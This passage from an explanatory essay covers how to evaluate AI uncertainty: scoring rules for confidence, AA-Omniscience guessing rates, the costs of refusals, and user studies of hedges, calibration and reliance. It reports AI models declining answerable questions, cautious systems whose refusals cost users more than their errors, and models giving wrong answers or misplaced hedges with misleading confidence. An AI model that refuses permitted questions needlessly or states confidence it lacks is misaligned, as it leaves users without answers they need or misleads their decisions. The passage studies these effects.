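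The weight on each rejection cost γ is proportional to γⁿ⁻¹, where n is a parameter. At n = 1, every rejection cost counts equally. At n = 0, most of the weight is on low rejection costs, which represent users for whom an error is far worse than a rejection. When n is very large, nearly all the weight is on users for whom rejecting an answer is about as bad as accepting a wrong one. These users accept every answer, so the score approaches the plain error rate.

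For open-ended questions, where the number of possible answers is very large, the formulas are short. Let q be the stated confidence:

- With n = 1, a right answer costs (1 − q)² and a wrong one costs 1 + q².
- With n = 0, a right answer costs 1 − q and a wrong one costs (1 − q) − ln(1 − q).

| Answer | n = 0 | n = 1 | n = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, stated at 99% | 4.62 | 1.98 | 1.01 |
| Wrong, stated at 60% | 1.32 | 1.36 | 1.01 |
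| Right, stated at 60% | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.00 |
| Right, stated at 99% | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Raising the confidence of a wrong answer from 60% to 99% more than triples its penalty at n = 0, increases it by less than half at n = 1 and makes no visible difference at n = 128. The n = 1 formulas are the Brier penalties plus 1 for each wrong answer, so the score is the Brier score plus the error rate.

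In the classification experiments, the choice of n could reverse a ranking. VGG19 made fewer mistakes than a much smaller model, ResNet20, and scored better at n = 1 (0.127 against 0.141). But it was more overconfident, and it scored worse at n = 0 (0.312 against 0.237). On this scale, a naive system that always states how common each category is scores 1. A GPT-2 model that sorted news articles by topic scored 1.005 at n = 0, so users who cared mostly about avoiding errors would have done slightly better with the naive system. The logarithmic score of the model's full set of probabilities did not reveal this, since it was 0.81 on the same scale, better than the naive system's.

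For generated answers, Estienne and colleagues used 455 trivia questions from the TriviaQA dataset. They marked the answers by hand after finding that automatic marking was often wrong. They took confidence from three places: the probability the model gave to the text it generated, the probability it gave to "true" when asked whether its answer was correct, and a number it stated on request. For Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the results were:

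| Source of confidence | Error rate | AURC | n = 0 | n = 1 | n = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the text | 0.119 | 0.025 | 0.272 | 0.182 | 0.120 |
| Probability of "true" | 0.119 | 0.026 | 0.573 | 0.205 | 0.132 |
| Stated number | 0.108 | 0.024 | 0.462 | 0.188 | 0.109 |

AURC hardly distinguishes the three. At n = 0, the probability of the text is far better than the stated number. At n = 128, the stated number does better because the answers given with it contained slightly fewer errors. Across the four models tested, the stated number was always best at n = 128 and never best at n = 0. This matters for chatbots because, of the three, users usually see only the stated number.

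Estienne and colleagues recommend n = 0 where accepting an error would have severe consequences. No value of n puts most of the weight on a middle range of rejection costs, so an evaluator who knows that users' costs fall in that range needs different weights.

### What AA-Omniscience measures

AA-Omniscience tests whether models know facts in fields such as law, health and software engineering, and whether they decline when they don't. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, built it partly in response to the argument by Kalai and colleagues. The models have no search tools. The instructions ask them to be clear when they don't know, adding that "it is better that you say this than get the wrong answer". The headline score is:

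100 × (right answers − wrong answers) ÷ all questions

Refusals and partly correct answers count as zero. The penalty for a wrong answer is therefore 1, and answering raises the expected score when confidence is above 50%. This suits a user for whom a wrong answer is twice as bad as having to look the fact up. The ten-minute shopper, whose threshold is 90%, would want far more refusals than the score rewards. The instructions given to the models also don't indicate the threshold.

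When the test was new, only three of 36 models scored above zero, so a system that refused every question would have ranked fourth. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a future version could reduce the penalty to 0.5. That would lower the score for refusing every question relative to attempting every question, but it would also lower the threshold to 33% and reward answers that are more likely wrong than right.

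The firm also publishes a "hallucination rate" to measure how often a model guesses when it doesn't know. Of the questions a model fails to answer correctly, this is the share on which it gives a wrong answer instead of a partial one or a refusal. Leading models differ widely. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version of the test, has 3,000 questions and gives rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy on the results page, at 68%, and a headline score of 46. Those figures imply that it answered about 22% of the questions wrongly, for a hallucination rate of about 69%.

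The rate can change quickly between models from the same developer. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that it fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra on the older version of the test.

### Why a low guessing rate is not enough

The guessing rate leaves out right answers, so a rate of 69% doesn't mean that 69% of a model's answers are wrong. Of the answers from Claude Fable 5.1 that were either right or wrong, about 24% were wrong. Leaving out right answers also means that a model can lower its rate just by refusing more. In an earlier set of results from Artificial Analysis, the lowest rate, 1%, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model.

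The guessing rate can penalise good decisions. Suppose a model is 80% sure of each of 100 answers, and its confidence is accurate. If it answers them all, it gets 80 right and 20 wrong, for a headline score of 60 and a guessing rate of 100%. Refusing them all would reduce the guessing rate to 0%, but it would also reduce the headline score to 0.

Combining the guessing rate with accuracy brings back a problem from the discussion of ECE, because the confidence at which another answer raises the expected score depends on how the model did on the other questions. Artificial Analysis combines them in its overall ranking of models, giving accuracy on this test a weight of 10% and the share of unknown questions on which the model did not guess a weight of 5%. Under these weights, a model that gets 60 of 100 questions right and 12 wrong should give another answer only if it is more than about 67%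 confident. For a model that gets 30 right and 21 wrong, the threshold is about 48%, although both models have a guessing rate of 30%. No single user's losses from wrong or missing answers follow such a rule.

### When caution costs more than it saves

An evaluator can compare a bold model with a cautious one by adding up their users' losses. In this invented example, each model gets 100 questions. Users trust every answer they get and look up every question the model declines. Each error counts as a loss of 10.

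| | Bold model | Cautious model |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 80 | 39 |
| Wrong | 10 | 1 |
| Declined | 10 | 60 |
| Guessing rate | 50% | 1.6% |
| Total cost when looking it up costs 1 | 110 | 70 |
| Total cost when looking it up costs 3 | 130 | 190 |

The cautious model guesses far less often and is the better choice for users who can look things up quickly. For other users, the total loss is 60 higher than with the bold model, because they have to make a phone call after each of the cautious model's 60 refusals. The models differ by 50 extra answers from the bold one, of which 41 are right and 9 wrong. Any user whose threshold is below the 82% success rate of these answers benefits from having them.

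The same comparison works for real models. Gemini 4 Carbon's published headline score of 54 and guessing rate of 11% imply that it answered about 59% of the questions correctly and 5% wrongly. Per 100 questions, Claude Fable 5.1 got about 9 more right and about 17 more wrong, so only about 35% of its additional answers were right. On these questions, Gemini 4 Carbon would be better for users who need more than about 35% confidence, such as those whose stakes match a penalty of 1, 3 or 9. Fable would be better for users with lower thresholds, for whom looking up an answer is at least about two-thirds as bad as being wrong. Fable's higher accuracy could matter more on easier questions, or when the models can search.

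A model can decline more often than another and still give as many correct answers. *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test of knowledge about people, places and other entities, found that Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B both described 38.8% of the entities correctly. Llama declined more often and gave false descriptions in 30% of cases, compared with 58.7% for Gemma. Anyone who prefers a refusal to a false answer is better off with Llama. On the same test, GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined about half the questions, and GPT-oss-20B declined 56%.

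Refusals do the most harm when the system would have been right. In a small test of 50 questions, *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) instructed models to abstain when they lacked evidence. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini stopped answering the questions they should have declined, but they also declined 10% of those they could have answered. An evaluator can detect this only by including answerable questions, because a system that always refuses would get a perfect score on a test with only unanswerable ones.

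Refusals also tend to annoy users. *KGHaluBench* recommends that a system which declines should tell the user where to find reliable information, which lowers C. Another option is to give the best guess with a stated confidence. Declining is blurring in Blackwell's sense, because it replaces many levels of confidence with one uninformative response. Suppose the bold model labelled its 50 extra answers "82% likely". Users whose C is 1 need 90% confidence to accept an answer, so they would check those 50 and have a total loss of 70, as with the cautious model. Users whose C is 3 need only 70%, so they would accept them and have a total loss of 130, as with the bold one.

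## Testing whether people decide better

The calculations so far assume that a user who reads "82% likely" takes it to mean 82%, compares it with her threshold and acts on the result. Real users may overlook the number, misread it, or understand it and do something else, and a score calculated from a system's output can't detect these problems. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) discusses a study by Fogliato and colleagues in which people estimated the chance that a defendant would be re-arrested and also predicted yes or no, with no fixed rule linking the two answers.

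Devic, Srinivasan and colleagues (2025), in *From Calibration to Collaboration*, examined 40 methods for estimating language models' uncertainty. Most of the papers on these methods used measures such as ECE or the Brier score on simple question-answering tasks, and few tested the methods with people. Devic and colleagues argue that good results on these measures don't show that a method helps anyone. They cite an experiment by Vodrahalli and colleagues in which people performed better with uncalibrated advice than with calibrated advice.

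### Designing the experiment

The experiment needs questions whose answers the evaluator knows and the participants don't. Participants also need something useful to do when an answer looks doubtful. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025) used hard geography questions, such as the capital of Kiribati. Participants saw only the start of a chatbot's reply, such as "I think it's", and chose between relying on it and looking up the answer. An evaluator could give participants the television shopper's choice of buying, checking or leaving. The chatbot in the test should make errors about as often as the real one, because the error rate affects how much checking is worthwhile.

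Participants must know how each outcome is scored. Otherwise they can't work out how likely an event must be before they should act on it, and the evaluator can't tell which decisions were good. Paying them by results gives them a reason to think, but only if using the stated uncertainty raises their pay noticeably. *The Rational Agent Benchmark for Data Visualization* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) shows how to check this in advance, using a hypothetical experiment about salting a car park. The forecast low is always 5°C, but the uncertainty around it varies, so the chance of freezing is 0.6%, 4.8%, 10.6% or 15.9%, each equally often. Participants lose 10 points for salting on a night that stays above freezing and 100 for failing to salt on a night that freezes.

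A participant who ignores the uncertainty does best by never salting, and loses 7.96 points a night on average. One who salts on the two riskier kinds of night loses 5.69. If participants earn $1 a night minus a cent for each point lost, using the uncertainty raises their average pay from 92.0 to 94.3 cents. Wu and colleagues conclude that such a small difference gives participants little incentive to look at the forecast.

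At least one group should see the same answers without the uncertainty cue. Devic and colleagues also recommend a group that gets no AI advice, since a cue can improve people's decisions with a chatbot and still leave them worse off than they would be without the chatbot. A group that knows only the system's overall accuracy would also be useful, because a hedge may help just by reminding people that the system makes mistakes, and a single sentence at the start could do that.

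The evaluator should then report separately how often participants accept right answers and how often they accept wrong ones. Suppose half the answers are right, and a hedge lowers overall acceptance from 80% to 60%. If acceptance falls to 60% for right and wrong answers alike, people have become warier but no better at telling them apart. If it falls to 78% for right answers and 42% for wrong ones, they have also become better at distinguishing right from wrong. The gap between the two acceptance rates, which measures this ability, is 0 percentage points in the first case and 36 in the second.

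### Comparing people with an ideal decision maker

If a cue doesn't improve decisions, it may contain too little information, or people may be using it badly. Jessica Hullman, Jason Hartline and their colleagues at Northwestern University separate these explanations by calculating how an ideal decision maker would score in the same experiment. The ideal decision maker knows how often each statement is right and always picks the action with the best average payoff. Its score without the cue is the baseline, and its score with the cue is the benchmark. The difference is the most the cue could be worth, which is 2.27 points a night in the salting example.

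Relative economic value compares users with someone who has perfect knowledge. The benchmark here compares participants with an ideal decision maker who has only the information they were given, so a gap between them reflects how well participants used that information. If participants score close to the benchmark, explaining the cue better won't help much, and the system needs a more informative cue.

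Wu and colleagues divide the shortfall from the benchmark into two losses. *Belief loss* comes from failing to tell the situations apart, as when a participant estimates the same chance of freezing every night. *Optimization loss* comes from not acting properly on what the participant did notice, as when someone gives high estimates on the risky nights and low ones on the others but never salts. A clearer display might help the first participant, while the second may need advice about when to act. The salting decisions alone are often too coarse to separate the two losses, so the evaluator should ask for a probability too.

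Guo and colleagues make a similar division for people who have their own answer and must decide whether to switch to the AI's. Suppose a user and a chatbot disagree on 100 yes/no questions, of which the chatbot gets 60 right and the user 40. An ideal decision maker with the same information as the user follows the chatbot on 60 questions and scores 80. The user follows it on 70 and scores 62. If the ideal decision maker had to follow it on 70 questions but could choose which, the score would be 76. So the user loses 4 points by following the chatbot too often and 14 by following it on the wrong questions.

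Guo and colleagues found this pattern when they reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered law school admission questions with an AI's help. Participants accepted the AI's answers too often, but this caused little of their loss. Most of it came from misjudging which answers to accept, so telling them to trust the AI less would not have helped much.

The same calculation can show that an experiment is unlikely to find an effect. In a study by Lai and Tan, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. The AI was so much better than the participants that someone who always followed it would score nearly as well as the ideal decision maker.

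The benchmark is hard to estimate when every question is different, because a single outcome doesn't show how likely it was. Guo and colleagues' main estimate in effect assumes the ideal decision maker knows how each question turned out, which sets the benchmark too high and exaggerates people's losses. They reached the same conclusions with a more conservative estimate that groups similar questions.

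### The same hedge in different places

In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) tested how much the placement of hedges matters. They used recordings of a puzzle game in which a person describes a piece and an AI tries to pick it from 24 similar-looking ones. The person knows the target pattern but can't see what the AI picked. The AI, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, often just repeated the person's vague description, which gave no sign of whether it had found the right piece.

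In the experiment, 210 people in the UK judged recorded moves from the point of view of the person giving instructions. They rated how likely each move was to be right and how confident the AI sounded. They then chose to accept the move, undo it, ask for an explanation or give a more specific instruction. Each participant saw one of five versions:

- The AI's default messages.
- The default messages plus a precise description of the piece it had picked.
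- The description plus a hedge on about half of the wrong moves and none of the right ones. The researchers placed these hedges using the true answers.
- The description plus the same hedge on moves where the model's own uncertainty was high.
- The default messages plus a view of the board.

| Version | Apparent confidence (0–100) | Accepted right moves | Accepted wrong moves | Value per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
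| Default messages | 85.5 | 79.0% | 78.3% | −0.21 |
| Description | 85.7 | 78.6% | 57.1% | −0.08 |
| Description, hedges placed by true answers | 58.5 | 73.7% | 36.4% | +0.04 |
| Description, hedges placed by model's uncertainty | 56.6 | 60.1% | 50.2% | −0.10 |
| Default messages, visible board | 83.3 | 64.8% | 30.1% | +0.04 |

The last column is a separate calculation from the paper's acceptance rates, not a result from the paper. It counts +1 for accepting a right move, −1 for accepting a wrong one and 0 for any other response, and uses the study's figure that 36.4% of the moves were right. For the default messages, the average score is 0.364 × 0.790 − 0.636 × 0.783, or −0.21.

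Rejecting every move would score 0, so three of the five groups would have done better that way. Even hedges placed according to the true answers brought the value to only 0.04, about a tenth of the 0.364 a participant would get by accepting all the right moves and no others.

With the default messages, participants accepted right and wrong moves at almost the same rate. The precise description cut acceptance of wrong moves by 21 percentage points without making the AI sound less confident. A chatbot can therefore help users catch mistakes by stating exactly what it did, even if it doesn't indicate how sure it is. For example, a shopping chatbot could give the exact model number of the product whose listing it read.

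The AI sounded about equally unsure in both hedged versions, so an evaluator who asked only how confident it sounded would have missed the difference between them. The researchers put hedges on 36 moves, all wrong. The model put hedges on 42 moves, of which 29 were wrong and 13 were right. So 69% of the moves the model hedged were wrong, compared with 64% of all moves.

Participants heeded the misplaced hedges. They accepted 49% of right moves when the model hedged on them, compared with 87% for the same moves without the hedge. Compared with the description alone, the model's hedges led participants to accept fewer moves overall, which helps when most moves are wrong. But the hedges also narrowed the gap between acceptance of right and wrong moves from 21.5 to 10.0 percentage points, and their net effect on value was slightly negative. The narrowing was not statistically significant, so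 the hedges may have been useless rather than harmful. The two hedged versions did differ significantly in how well participants told right moves from wrong ones.

The model's hedges lacked the information people needed to decide better, so even an ideal decision maker would have gained nothing from them. In this study, the model's stated beliefs distinguished right moves from wrong ones no better than chance. Most unhedged moves were also wrong, so at these payoffs, someone who knew only which moves were hedged would have done best to reject every move. With the researchers' hedges, by contrast, accepting every unhedged move and rejecting every hedged one would have scored about 0.05. Participants came close to that score, although they also had the descriptions to help them.

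The results depend on the payoffs. If the penalty for accepting a wrong move were 2 instead of 1, the visible board would score −0.15 and the researchers' hedges −0.19, so rejecting everything would beat both. If the penalty were 0.5, the researchers' hedges would score 0.15, the visible board 0.14 and the description alone 0.10, all higher than the 0.05 from accepting everything.

Participants judged recordings, so their choices had no effect on the game. In a real game, asking for an explanation might lead to the right piece, so asking would be worth more than the 0 it scores here. The version that placed hedges using the true answers shows what hedging could achieve with a much better signal, since no real system could place them that way. Newer models don't clearly provide such a signal. When Poelitz and colleagues tested GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 on a larger set of moves, the models'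 uncertainty predicted their own errors only weakly, with discrimination between 0.55 and 0.66.

### Hedges as a reminder to check

Hedges can also improve decisions without indicating which answers are wrong. In Kim, Liao and colleagues' *I'm Not Sure, But* (2024), 404 people in the US answered eight yes/no medical questions. Three groups saw answers from a fictional AI search engine. The researchers took these answers from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing in 2023 and chose the questions so that exactly half the answers were right. Participants could follow the links in each answer or search the web themselves.

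In one group, a randomly chosen half of the answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me". In another, the hedges were impersonal, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". A third group saw answers without hedges, and a fourth saw no AI answers.

| Group | Questions answered correctly | Minutes per question |
|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 63.9% | 2.13 |
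| AI with impersonal hedges | 67.9% | 2.03 |
| AI with first-person hedges | 72.8% | 2.10 |
| No AI | 74.2% | 1.57 |

The improvement was statistically significant for first-person hedges but not for impersonal ones. Later papers disagree about this result. Poelitz and colleagues say the study found that hedges reduced acceptance without improving accuracy, but the original paper reports that accuracy improved.

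This result is surprising because the hedges fell on right and wrong answers at random. Participants also couldn't have gained simply by agreeing with the AI less often, because it was right half the time, and rejecting answers at random would have lost as many right answers as it avoided wrong ones. The most likely explanation is that the hedges led people to check. In the first-person group, participants reported using their own web search for 34.1% of hedged answers and 23.0% of unhedged answers.

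The effect also seems to have spread to answers without a hedge. When the AI was wrong and didn't hedge, the first-person group still got 43.6% of the questions right, compared with 33.0% in the group that never saw a hedge. The puzzle study found a similar pattern. Participants accepted 37% of unhedged wrong moves if they had seen the researchers' hedges on other moves, and 51% if they had seen only descriptions. Both comparisons are exploratory, but they suggest that hedging helps partly as a general reminder that the system makes mistakes.

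The value of such a reminder depends on how often the system is wrong. With the earlier losses of 1 for a check and 10 for an uncaught error, an extra check reduces the shopper's loss by 4 on average if the chatbot is right half the time, but increases it by 0.5 if the chatbot is right 95% of the time. The AI in this study was so unreliable that people did better without it, and the first-person hedges brought accuracy roughly back to the level of the group with no AI. With a more accurate system, the same hedges might mostly waste people's time.

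### When people can't act on their doubts

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured people's beliefs about answers as well as their decisions. In the main experiments, 301 participants read answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o and estimated the chance that each answer was right. They consistently overestimated the answers' accuracy when they read the models' default explanations. Their estimates also barely separated right answers from wrong ones, with discrimination of 0.59 to 0.60, compared with 0.75 to 0.78 for confidence calculated from the models' internal probabilities. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at spotting mistakes.

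Steyvers and colleagues then had the models write versions that began with phrases such as "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Participants saw these versions regardless of how confident the model was. The researchers simulated a chatbot whose wording matches its confidence by keeping only participants' responses to versions where the two happened to match. In this subset, participants' estimates were closer to the models' true accuracy and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

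On the multiple-choice questions, participants also had to choose an answer themselves, but matching the wording to the model's confidence didn't make these choices more accurate. Participants could recognise doubtful answers but didn't know enough to correct them. When they chose a different answer from the model's, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions.

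The shopper, by contrast, can read the manufacturer's page, so the same improvement in spotting doubtful answers could prevent costly mistakes. An evaluator who tests a cue without offering the actions that real users have may therefore wrongly conclude that the cue is worthless. An experiment could also overstate a cue's value if it puts a search box beside every answer when real users would have to make a phone call.

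### One score or a mark on every word

An AI can express its uncertainty about a long answer as a single score or in more detail. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) compared these options with 192 people, who answered eight yes/no medical questions using responses from GPT-4o mini. Half the responses were right. One group saw no uncertainty information, one saw a score for the whole response, one saw a score for each step of the reasoning, and one saw every word shaded by its uncertainty.

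| Uncertainty shown | Agreed when AI was right | Agreed when AI was wrong | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.7% | 51.7% | 65.7% |
| Whole response | 76.6% | 55.1% | 61.7% |
| Each step | 82.0% | 51.9% | 64.6% |
| Each word | 88.6% | 57.3% | 64.8% |

None of the displays improved accuracy, and the differences between the groups were not statistically significant. Shading each word raised agreement with the AI by about six percentage points, whether the AI was right or wrong. An evaluator who treated agreement as evidence that the display helped would have been misled.

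Participants who saw a score for each step checked less. They clicked links on 31.8% of questions, compared with 55.7% in the group that saw no uncertainty information, and they also searched the web less. Villavicencio and colleagues treat more checking as generally desirable. But checking takes time, so less checking with the same accuracy would be an improvement. The study can't establish that accuracy stayed the same, because its sample size was chosen to detect a doubling of the odds of a correct answer, which here means a change from about 66% correct to 79%. It could easily have missed a five-point drop in accuracy, which for many users would outweigh the time saved.

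The displays also differed in the source of their scores, as well as in their level of detail. The word shading came from the model's internal probabilities, while the other scores came from asking the model how uncertain it was. To tell whether a display failed because of its design or because its scores were uninformative, an evaluator would have to calculate how much an ideal decision maker could have gained from each set of scores.

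Marking uncertainty still leaves users to decide what to check first. *U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that sorts the doubtful parts of a long answer by priority, explains why each may be unreliable and suggests what to do about it. In a test with 18 people who, like the fact-checker in the earlier example, could check only a limited amount, the tool helped them use their checks more efficiently than plain confidence cues did.

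### Paid decisions with weather forecasts

Weather researchers have run experiments that come closer to the design described above. In *A Laboratory Study of the Benefits of Including Uncertainty Information in Weather Forecasts*, Roulston and colleagues (2006) asked people to decide whether to salt roads and paid them according to the results. Salting cost money, but leaving the roads untreated on a freezing night cost more. People who saw the temperature forecast with its uncertainty earned more on average than those who saw only the temperature.

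Joslyn and LeClerc used a similar task in *Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions and Attenuate the Effects of Forecast Error* (2012). People who saw the probability of freezing made better decisions than those who saw only the forecast low. They salted more often when it was worthwhile and less often when it wasn't. Advice on whether to salt didn't improve decisions on its own, but people did best with both the advice and the probability. A chatbot could similarly state its confidence in a claim and suggest checking it before an expensive purchase.

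These results are more encouraging than those for chatbots, but the conditions were more favourable. The forecasts contained useful information, the costs were explicit, and participants could always protect themselves by salting. In the puzzle study, the model's hedges did not contain useful information, and in the multiple-choice experiments, participants had no equivalent of salting. The weather experiments therefore show that ordinary people can use probabilities to make better decisions, but they do not show that people will do so with any chatbot that states probabilities.

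### Learning from feedback

Someone who uses a system for months may learn that the answers it gives with 95% confidence are right only about 75% of the time. *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026) studies how people recalibrate an AI's confidence signals in this way. Poelitz and colleagues cite research by Rechkemmer and Yin in which a model's observed accuracy affected people's acceptance of its answers more than its stated confidence did.

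Eight questions are too few for participants to learn much about a system's reliability, even if they find out the right answer each time. A system that is right 80% of the time will get all eight right about 17% of the time, and one that is right 90% of the time will do so about 43% of the time. A participant who sees eight right answers can't tell which system she is using. Learning what each confidence level means takes longer, because participants have to see several outcomes at each level.

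An evaluator can measure learning by giving participants several rounds of questions, with the correct answers after each round, and comparing their decisions in the first and last rounds. The first round shows the cue's value to new users, and the last comes closer to its value to experienced users. The study also needs a group that gets the same feedback without the cue because, as Wu and colleagues point out, people who get feedback over many trials may learn that one fixed action usually works and stop looking at the cue.

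The feedback should also resemble what users get in real life. As in the experiment by Liang and colleagues, people who buy nothing may never learn whether the answer was right. A shopper who leaves whenever the chatbot hedges could keep trusting its hedges even if most of the hedged answers are correct. An experiment that tells participants whether each answer was right would make learning look easier than it is.

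### The limits of short online studies

None of the four chatbot experiments tied participants' pay to their decisions. People who gain nothing by checking may check less than they would before a real purchase, or they may check more to seem conscientious to the researchers. Kim and colleagues note that people may also behave differently when they look up their own symptoms than when they answer questions someone else chose.

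The participants who remain in the results may be unusually careful. Kim and colleagues excluded 252 of 656 complete responses under rules they had set in advance, and Villavicencio and colleagues excluded 83 of 275 people for failing screening or attention checks. These exclusions remove bots and random clicking, but the real users of chatbots include people who skim. If careful readers notice hedges more often, the results will overstate how much hedges help the public.

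Results in one language may not carry over to another. Rathi and colleagues had bilingual people do the same task in English and Japanese, and found that they were significantly more likely to rely on a hedged answer in Japanese. Hedges are more common in ordinary Japanese, so readers may take them as politeness. A company that sells in both languages should test its wording in each.

Once a system is in use, the evaluator can run a longer test on real decisions. The television shop could show the chatbot's stated confidence to a random half of its customers, then compare how often the two groups return a set because it lacks a feature they asked about. Counting only returns would make an overcautious chatbot look good, because it could reduce returns by discouraging purchases. The shop would also have to count completed purchases, measure the time customers spent checking, and follow up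 with some of those who left without buying to find out whether a hedge had discouraged them from buying a set that would have suited them.

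## Comparing preference ratings with decision outcomes

The television shop could also ask its customers to rate the chatbot's answers, then rank the chatbot's versions both by these ratings and by how well customers' decisions turned out. If the two rankings usually agreed, an evaluator could rely on ratings, which are much cheaper to collect.

### Running the comparison

The evaluator needs ratings and decisions for the same answers, from people with the same stakes. Each participant reads an answer, rates it, and then buys, checks or leaves. The evaluator calculates the average rating and average loss for each version, then counts the pairs of versions in which the better-rated one also has the lower loss. Five versions give ten pairs, while two versions give only one, which the ratings would order correctly half the time by chance.

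Users can give better answers higher ratings within every version of an AI and still rank the versions wrongly, so checking whether better answers get higher ratings isn't enough. In this invented example, two versions each answer 100 shoppers and are wrong 20 times. One always answers a flat "yes". The other adds "I'm not sure, but" to 30 answers, half of which are wrong. Shoppers check every hedged answer and trust the rest. Each check subtracts 1 from the decision value, and each uncaught error subtracts 10.

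| Kind of answer | Rating (1–5) | Loss per answer | Flat version | Hedging version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, no hedge | 4.5 | 0 | 80 | 65 |
| Wrong, no hedge | 3.5 | 10 | 20 | 5 |
| Hedged | 3.0 | 1 | 0 | 30 |
| **Average rating** | | | **4.3** | **4.0** |
| **Total loss** | | | **200** | **80** |

Within each version, higher-rated answers tend to lead to lower losses. But the flat version has the higher average rating and two and a half times the loss, because these shoppers dislike a hedge more than an error they haven't discovered yet. An evaluator who looked only at individual answers would miss this difference and conclude that ratings are a good guide.

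### Studies that measured ratings and accuracy together

Few studies have collected both preference ratings and decision outcomes. Most of those that have measure outcomes by counting correct answers, which treats every mistake as equally serious. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) showed people photographs of meals and asked whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients. A simulated AI recommended an answer and was right 75% of the time. Sixty-five participants saw two kinds of explanation, each for half of the 24 questions. One listed the main ingredients the AI had recognised, and the other showed four meals it had classed as similar.

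Most participants preferred the ingredient lists to the similar meals (63%) and found them more helpful (68%). Overall accuracy was about the same with both. But when the AI was wrong, participants answered correctly 63% of the time with the similar meals and 48% with the lists. When the AI was right, they answered correctly 78% of the time with the similar meals and 81% with the lists, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

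Whether the participants preferred the worse explanation depends on how often the AI is wrong. At the study's error rate of 25%, these figures work out to about 26 mistakes per 100 questions with the similar meals and 27 with the lists. If the small difference on correct recommendations is real, the lists would lead to fewer mistakes when the AI is wrong less than one time in six.

Other ratings in the same experiment were consistent with performance. When the AI gave explanations, participants trusted it more, found it more helpful, and answered more questions correctly (74%, against 68% without explanations).

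People's preferences changed with the task. When Buçinca and colleagues asked a separate group to predict what the AI would decide, 62% preferred the similar meals. Predicting the AI's decision forced people to study the explanations, while people making their own decisions could skim them. An annotator paid to examine a chatbot's answers is more like the people predicting, and a shopper is more like the people deciding, so their preferences may not match.

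Explanations can also make people surer without making them more accurate. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), 27 people solved visual puzzles alone, then saw the AI's answer, and then saw an explanation of it. They could change their own answer each time. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw the AI's answer, and was 48.8% after the explanation. Confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, went from 3.66 to 3.61 after the AI's answer, and then to 3.81 after the explanation. People who feel surer after reading an explanation may well rate it as helpful, although confidence in one's own answer isn't a preference rating.

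Two larger experiments by Cohen and colleagues found better agreement between ratings and accuracy. In one, 80 people answered law school admission questions with help from an AI that was right on six questions out of ten. One group saw only the AI's answers and got 48.5% right. The others also saw one of three kinds of support, which they rated from 1 to 5:

| Support | Understanding | Clarity | Trust | Questions answered correctly |
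|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's explanation | 4.40 | 4.40 | 4.45 | 72.5% |
| Expert's explanation | 3.85 | 3.70 | 3.80 | 55.5% |
| Probability of each option | 3.26 | 3.74 | 4.00 | 47.0% |

The AI's explanations had the highest ratings and the highest accuracy. The order of the other two depends on which rating an evaluator uses. Participants reported understanding the expert's explanations better than the probabilities but trusting the probabilities more, although the differences in trust weren't statistically significant.

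In the other experiment, 100 people solved visual puzzles. The probabilities had the highest ratings and the highest accuracy (60.5%), although the differences in accuracy between the kinds of AI support could be due to chance. The same display ranked first for accuracy on one task and last on the other, so an evaluator can't assume that ratings or accuracy will carry over to a new task.

*It Matters How You Say It* (Sabouri, Saghi et al., 2026) compared eight styles of advice. Ninety-eight people judged whether 40 claims were true and could ask for advice before giving their final answer. They most preferred Alternative Framing, which surrounds the relevant fact with extra context. It raised accuracy by about 10 percentage points, but this gain wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.088). Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 22 points, the largest gain for which the paper gives a figure.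 The paper also describes the gain from plainly stating the key fact as the largest, but gives no figure for it. Both gains were statistically significant, but participants ranked both styles in the middle for preference.

This is weak evidence that preference and accuracy conflict. Each style covered only five claims, and each claim appeared with only one style, so a style's result may reflect its claims rather than the style itself. Of the 40 claims, 26 were false, so someone who answered "false" every time would have scored 65%, better than the 56% participants scored before they saw any advice. A style that made people more suspicious could therefore raise accuracy without helping them tell true claims from false ones. Finally, a 10-point gain that isn't statistically significant could still be real.

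Xu, Song and Lee (2025) had 156 people play the word-guessing game Codenames with suggestions from an AI that expressed low, medium or high uncertainty. Medium uncertainty led to the highest trust, the highest satisfaction and the best performance, so an evaluator who chose the wording by satisfaction would also have chosen the best one for performance. But medium uncertainty did best whether or not the AI was accurate, so the result doesn't show that the hedges helped players work out which suggestions to doubt.

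### Satisfaction with false answers and refusals

Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest evidence that people dislike refusals in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, but they didn't measure decisions. They prepared a true and a false answer to each of 36 general questions and had 599 people in the US rate responses to 18 of them. One group saw nine true answers and nine false ones. For the other groups, two or four of the 18 responses were refusals, with or without a reason, such as that the AI had found conflicting information.

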